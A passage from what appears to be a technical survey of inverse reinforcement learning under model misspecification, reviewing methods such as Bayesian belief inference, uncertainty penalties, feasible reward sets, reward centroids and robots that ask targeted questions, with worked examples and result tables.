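An opponent that is too strong makes the learner overcautious. When the two noise levels in that gridworld were within five percentage points of each other, the learner did worse with the 10% opponent than with the 5% one. When the demonstrator's environment was less noisy than the learner's, the standard method generally did well on its own.

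The main comparison also favours the robust method because it uses the opponent strength that performed best in each setting, which a real user couldn't find without knowing the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting p to half of an estimate of D. Their general bound for the robust learner is looser than the standard learner's whenever the standard learner can match the record, so the theory doesn't guarantee an improvement.

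### Assuming that the demonstrator knows her environment

A learner that can't experiment must estimate the transition probabilities from recorded data. Its estimates are unreliable for actions that nobody took, and planning tends to favor actions whose value the estimates exaggerate.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward together with the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment. They choose both to maximise the average, over recorded steps, of

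log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s'|s,a)

Here P̂ represents her beliefs about the transition probabilities, and π is the soft-optimal policy for the trial reward under those beliefs. The second term acts as a prior that her beliefs are accurate, and λ sets its strength.

Without this prior, the record is not enough to separate beliefs from rewards. For example, the market trader opens her stall 63% of the time. That rate fits either a reward of −0.5 for opening if she believes she will get a permit, or a reward of 0.007 if she believes the town refuses half of all permits. Wei and colleagues prove that a suitable change in the reward can offset any change in beliefs.

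The prior also makes the learner cautious. When λ is large, fitting the demonstrator's choices amounts to maximising

(expected total reward of the recorded behaviour) − E[V(s₀)]

where V(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state under her beliefs. The learner can increase this difference by making V(s₀) smaller, and one way to do that is to assume that actions have worse outcomes. The prior prevents this for actions in the record, because their outcomes are known. It leaves the learner free to assume the worst about the others, so the learner plans as if untried actions turn out badly.

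This can be a sensible inference. If a driver who knows the area never takes a short cut across a field, cars probably get stuck there. But she may never have noticed the short cut, or she may prefer the view from the road. The learner avoids the field under any of these explanations, so its policy works. Once somebody paves the field, the explanations predict different choices. A learner that assumed cars get stuck there will then expect the driver to take the short cut, and it will be wrong if she prefers the view.

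Wei and colleagues compared inferred rewards with the true one in a 5 × 5 grid, where the demonstrator walked from one corner to the opposite corner. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the learner assigned high rewards only to squares near the goal. With λ at 0.001, it also assigned them to squares much further away, and its dynamics model allowed impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. A learner that estimated the transition probabilities first and then held them fixed also spread its rewards too widely. A strong prior therefore made the inferred reward more accurate, at least for a demonstrator who took an efficient route through a simple grid.

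Their larger tests used three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each robot, the learner had ten expert trajectories and one of three sets of other recorded movements, which made nine settings in all. The new methods outperformed competing methods in six settings and came very close to the best in two more. The tests measured only task performance, and the demonstrators were trained controllers with no human biases.

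The prior protects against gaps in the learner's knowledge, but it can do harm when the human has false beliefs. With a large λ, the learner assumes that the player who confused the left and right keys knows what each key does, so it infers the opposite of her actual preference. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased people to future work.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

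In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), Zeng, Li and colleagues make the learner cautious more directly. They train several neural networks to predict the result of each action. They then infer the reward by maximum likelihood, assuming the demonstrator is soft-optimal for the reward plus a penalty U(s,a). In their experiments, U becomes more negative as the networks' predictions become less certain.

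They prove that the recorded data need to cover only the states and actions the demonstrator visits. With enough such data and a reward that is linear in its features, the inferred reward explains her behaviour almost as well as any reward could under the assumed model. The guarantee is about predicting behaviour, and many rewards can predict the same behaviour equally well.

The table gives the average true reward on the three MuJoCo robots as a percentage of the expert's, with the result for the best of three rival methods in brackets. Each learner had 5,000 expert demonstrations, and the columns show the source of the other recorded movements.

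| Robot | Partly trained controller | That controller's practice runs | Mix that includes expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70% (88%) | 87% (88%) | 95% (95%) |
| HalfCheetah | 63% (37%) | 76% (37%) | 92% (37%) |
| Walker2d | 74% (59%) | 74% (59%) | 78% (59%) |

The gains are large for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but Zeng and colleagues' method never had the best average on Hopper. Two of the three competing methods learned from the expert demonstrations alone, so some of the advantage may come from the extra data rather than the penalty.

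The penalty can also distort the inferred reward. It reflects the learner's uncertainty, but during inference the learner treats it as something the demonstrator cares about. Suppose she likes two routes equally and takes each half of the time, and the learner applies a penalty of 1 to the second because it has little data on it. To explain her choices, the learner must infer that the second route is worth 1 more than the first. As long as it keeps the penalty, the two errors cancel and it imitates her perfectly. If someone later uses the reward without the penalty, the reward will wrongly favour the second route.

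More data may not remove this bias. The penalty in the experiments depends on the spread of next states that the networks predict, and in a random environment that spread stays wide however much data they are trained on. The learner would then overestimate the reward of any gamble the demonstrator takes.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a reward inferred with one dataset was useful on another. They inferred a reward using the dataset that includes expert data, used it to label the movements in the practice runs, and trained a new policy on the labeled data. The policy did about as well as one from inference on the practice runs themselves. This shows that the reward carries over to another dataset for the same robot, but not that it would work for a robot with different physics.

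### Keeping every reward that fits

Another way to reduce dependence on a decision model is to assume only that the demonstrator isn't too far from optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this idea to several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the user specifies ε, the most that demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of optimal. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. To give ε a fixed meaning, it considers only nonnegative rewards that sum to 1.

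The guarantees require each demonstrator's declared shortfall to be at least as large as her actual shortfall under every reward that the learner hopes to recover. Adding a demonstrator can then only shrink the set of candidate rewards, and it never removes any that the learner hopes to recover.

Kim and colleagues then bound how far an ideal demonstrator's policy can be from optimal under any reward left in the set. The first bound is small if a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the ideal one and has a small declared shortfall. The second is small if the demonstrators vary enough that each badly wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit, even if none of them is near-ideal. That limit must be nearly exact, because a very generous limit is safe but rules out few rewards.

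The diner who orders curry 90% of the time, and soup and liver 5% each, shows how much depends on the declared shortfall. Her true values of 3, 2 and 0 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0 when scaled to sum to 1, and her choices fall short of always ordering curry by 0.04. Kim and colleagues suggest picking the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline, such as choosing at random. For the diner, this rule gives:

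| Declared shortfall | Inferred reward for curry | Is the true reward in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.47 | No |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Yes |

Curry comes first each time, but the method never establishes that soup is better than liver. The declared shortfall has much the same effect as β in the Boltzmann-rational model. If the learner assumes the diner is less careful, it infers a stronger preference from the same orders. The approach, which Kim and colleagues call model-free, avoids a formula for choice probabilities, but the shortfall is still an assumption about how closely people's actions follow their wants.

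Setting the allowed shortfall too low also produces no warning sign. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies any limit. The set of allowed rewards is therefore never empty, and it still contains many others when it excludes the true reward.

In the main experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and most demonstrators knew where only some of the portals led. Kim and colleagues declared a shortfall of 0.1 for every demonstrator. They measured how far the ideal policy was from optimal under the inferred reward, so 0 is best. The table shows averages over 20 maps for their method and for maximum entropy inference with β fixed at 1.

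| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first row, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal, so the data include optimal behaviour. The second row is more impressive because none of its demonstrators performs well alone. Maximum entropy inference barely improves, since it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

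This measure comes closer to testing the learned reward than a robot's return does, but it shows only whether the ideal policy ranks highest under that reward. A reward that is equal everywhere would also get a perfect score of 0. The rule for choosing a reward is meant to avoid such uninformative rewards.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score chains of calculator commands. It learned from up to five demonstrators, each able to use one of five tools. The scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy inference averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from constant scores.

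When the true shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. This is reasonable when the task has a known measure of success, but harder to apply when the user is trying to find out what the reward is.

### Averaging the rewards that fit

A learner in a new environment must choose one policy, even if many rewards fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing approaches into three kinds. Some use any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be too conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit.

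A policy's expected return is linear in the reward function, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return under the average reward function. The learner therefore only has to plan for that average, called the centroid. Supervised reward inference relies on the same fact, but takes the weights for the average from labelled examples of other people. Without such examples, the weights have to come from a prior.

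A prior that looks neutral may favour actions that lead to more options, even before the learner has seen any behaviour. The usual prior draws each reward independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Suppose action A ends the episode, action B leads to a choice between two more actions, and γ = 1. Under this prior, B is the better first action 64% of the time, because the demonstrator can take the better of the two later actions.

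Lazzati and Metelli propose priors designed to remove this bias, so that the learner does not initially favour any policy the demonstrator might show. In the example, such a prior has to lower the reward of B relative to A to offset B's extra option. But in a new environment where B leads to only one further action, there is no extra option to offset, so the same prior favours A. Lazzati and Metelli prove that their priors can be biased in new environments.

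Averaging the rewards that fit the demonstrations addresses the ambiguity among them, but it does not correct for a wrong decision model. The method requires the learner to know which of the three standard models the demonstrator follows. In the earlier example where four worthless actions follow B, every reward that fits under the MCE model puts the path through B 0.386 below A, so the average of those rewards does too, although B is worth 1 more than A.

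### Why a good fit proves little

A learner that can't correct its model may still be able to detect that the model is wrong. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a way to do this for robots that learn from people's demonstrations and physical corrections. The robot estimates β along with the reward. If even the best available reward explains the person's behavior poorly, the estimated β is low, and the robot learns less from that behavior.

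Suppose a robot's reward can depend only on the length of a route. A person takes the short route on half of her trips and the long one on the other half, to avoid a laptop that is then on the short route. No preference about length explains these choices, so the fitted β is close to 0. The robot should doubt its list of features, although a person who chose at random would produce the same low β.

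A high β is less informative, because the wrong reward can also fit the behaviour well. It does for the player who confused the keys, since she presses "right" consistently. A bias leads to poor fit only if no available reward would produce the same behaviour.

A wrong decision model is less likely to produce a poor fit when the class of rewards is more flexible. If the learner can assign any reward to each action in each state, a reward equal to the log-probability of each action fits every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. The fit is then perfect whichever decision model produced the behaviour. A large neural network can come close to this flexibility. Designers often make the reward more flexible to improve a poor fit, which may remove the only sign that the decision model is wrong.

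Wrong assumptions about the environment can go undetected in the same way. Viano and colleagues point out that, for any of a wide class of assumed environments, a learner can find a reward that exactly reproduces the demonstrator's state visits. In their example, a learner that assumes no slips infers that the demonstrator chose the good state 90% of the time, and one that assumes 5% slips infers 94.7%. Both match the observed visits, so the fit can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

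New behaviour from the same environment won't test the model, because a perfect fit predicts that behaviour too. The learner needs a restriction that the data could contradict, such as a short list of features or a requirement that one reward explain behaviour in several environments.

Another option is to collect new evidence from the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. For example, someone carrying a mug might pass a laptop at a different distance each time, and the robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the distance or was concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

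The robot first simulates policies that do and don't optimise each feature, to learn how much variation to expect in each case. It then works out which features the person probably neglected, using a language model to judge which ones are likely to matter for the task. It tells her, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind, without requiring her to explain anything.

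The method was tested in a simulated tabletop task and with people guiding a real robot arm. Its targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. This is direct evidence of a more accurate reward, not just better task performance. But the method detects only what people neglect. If someone misjudges distances and always carries the mug too close to the laptop, the distance hardly varies, so the robot does not ask about it.
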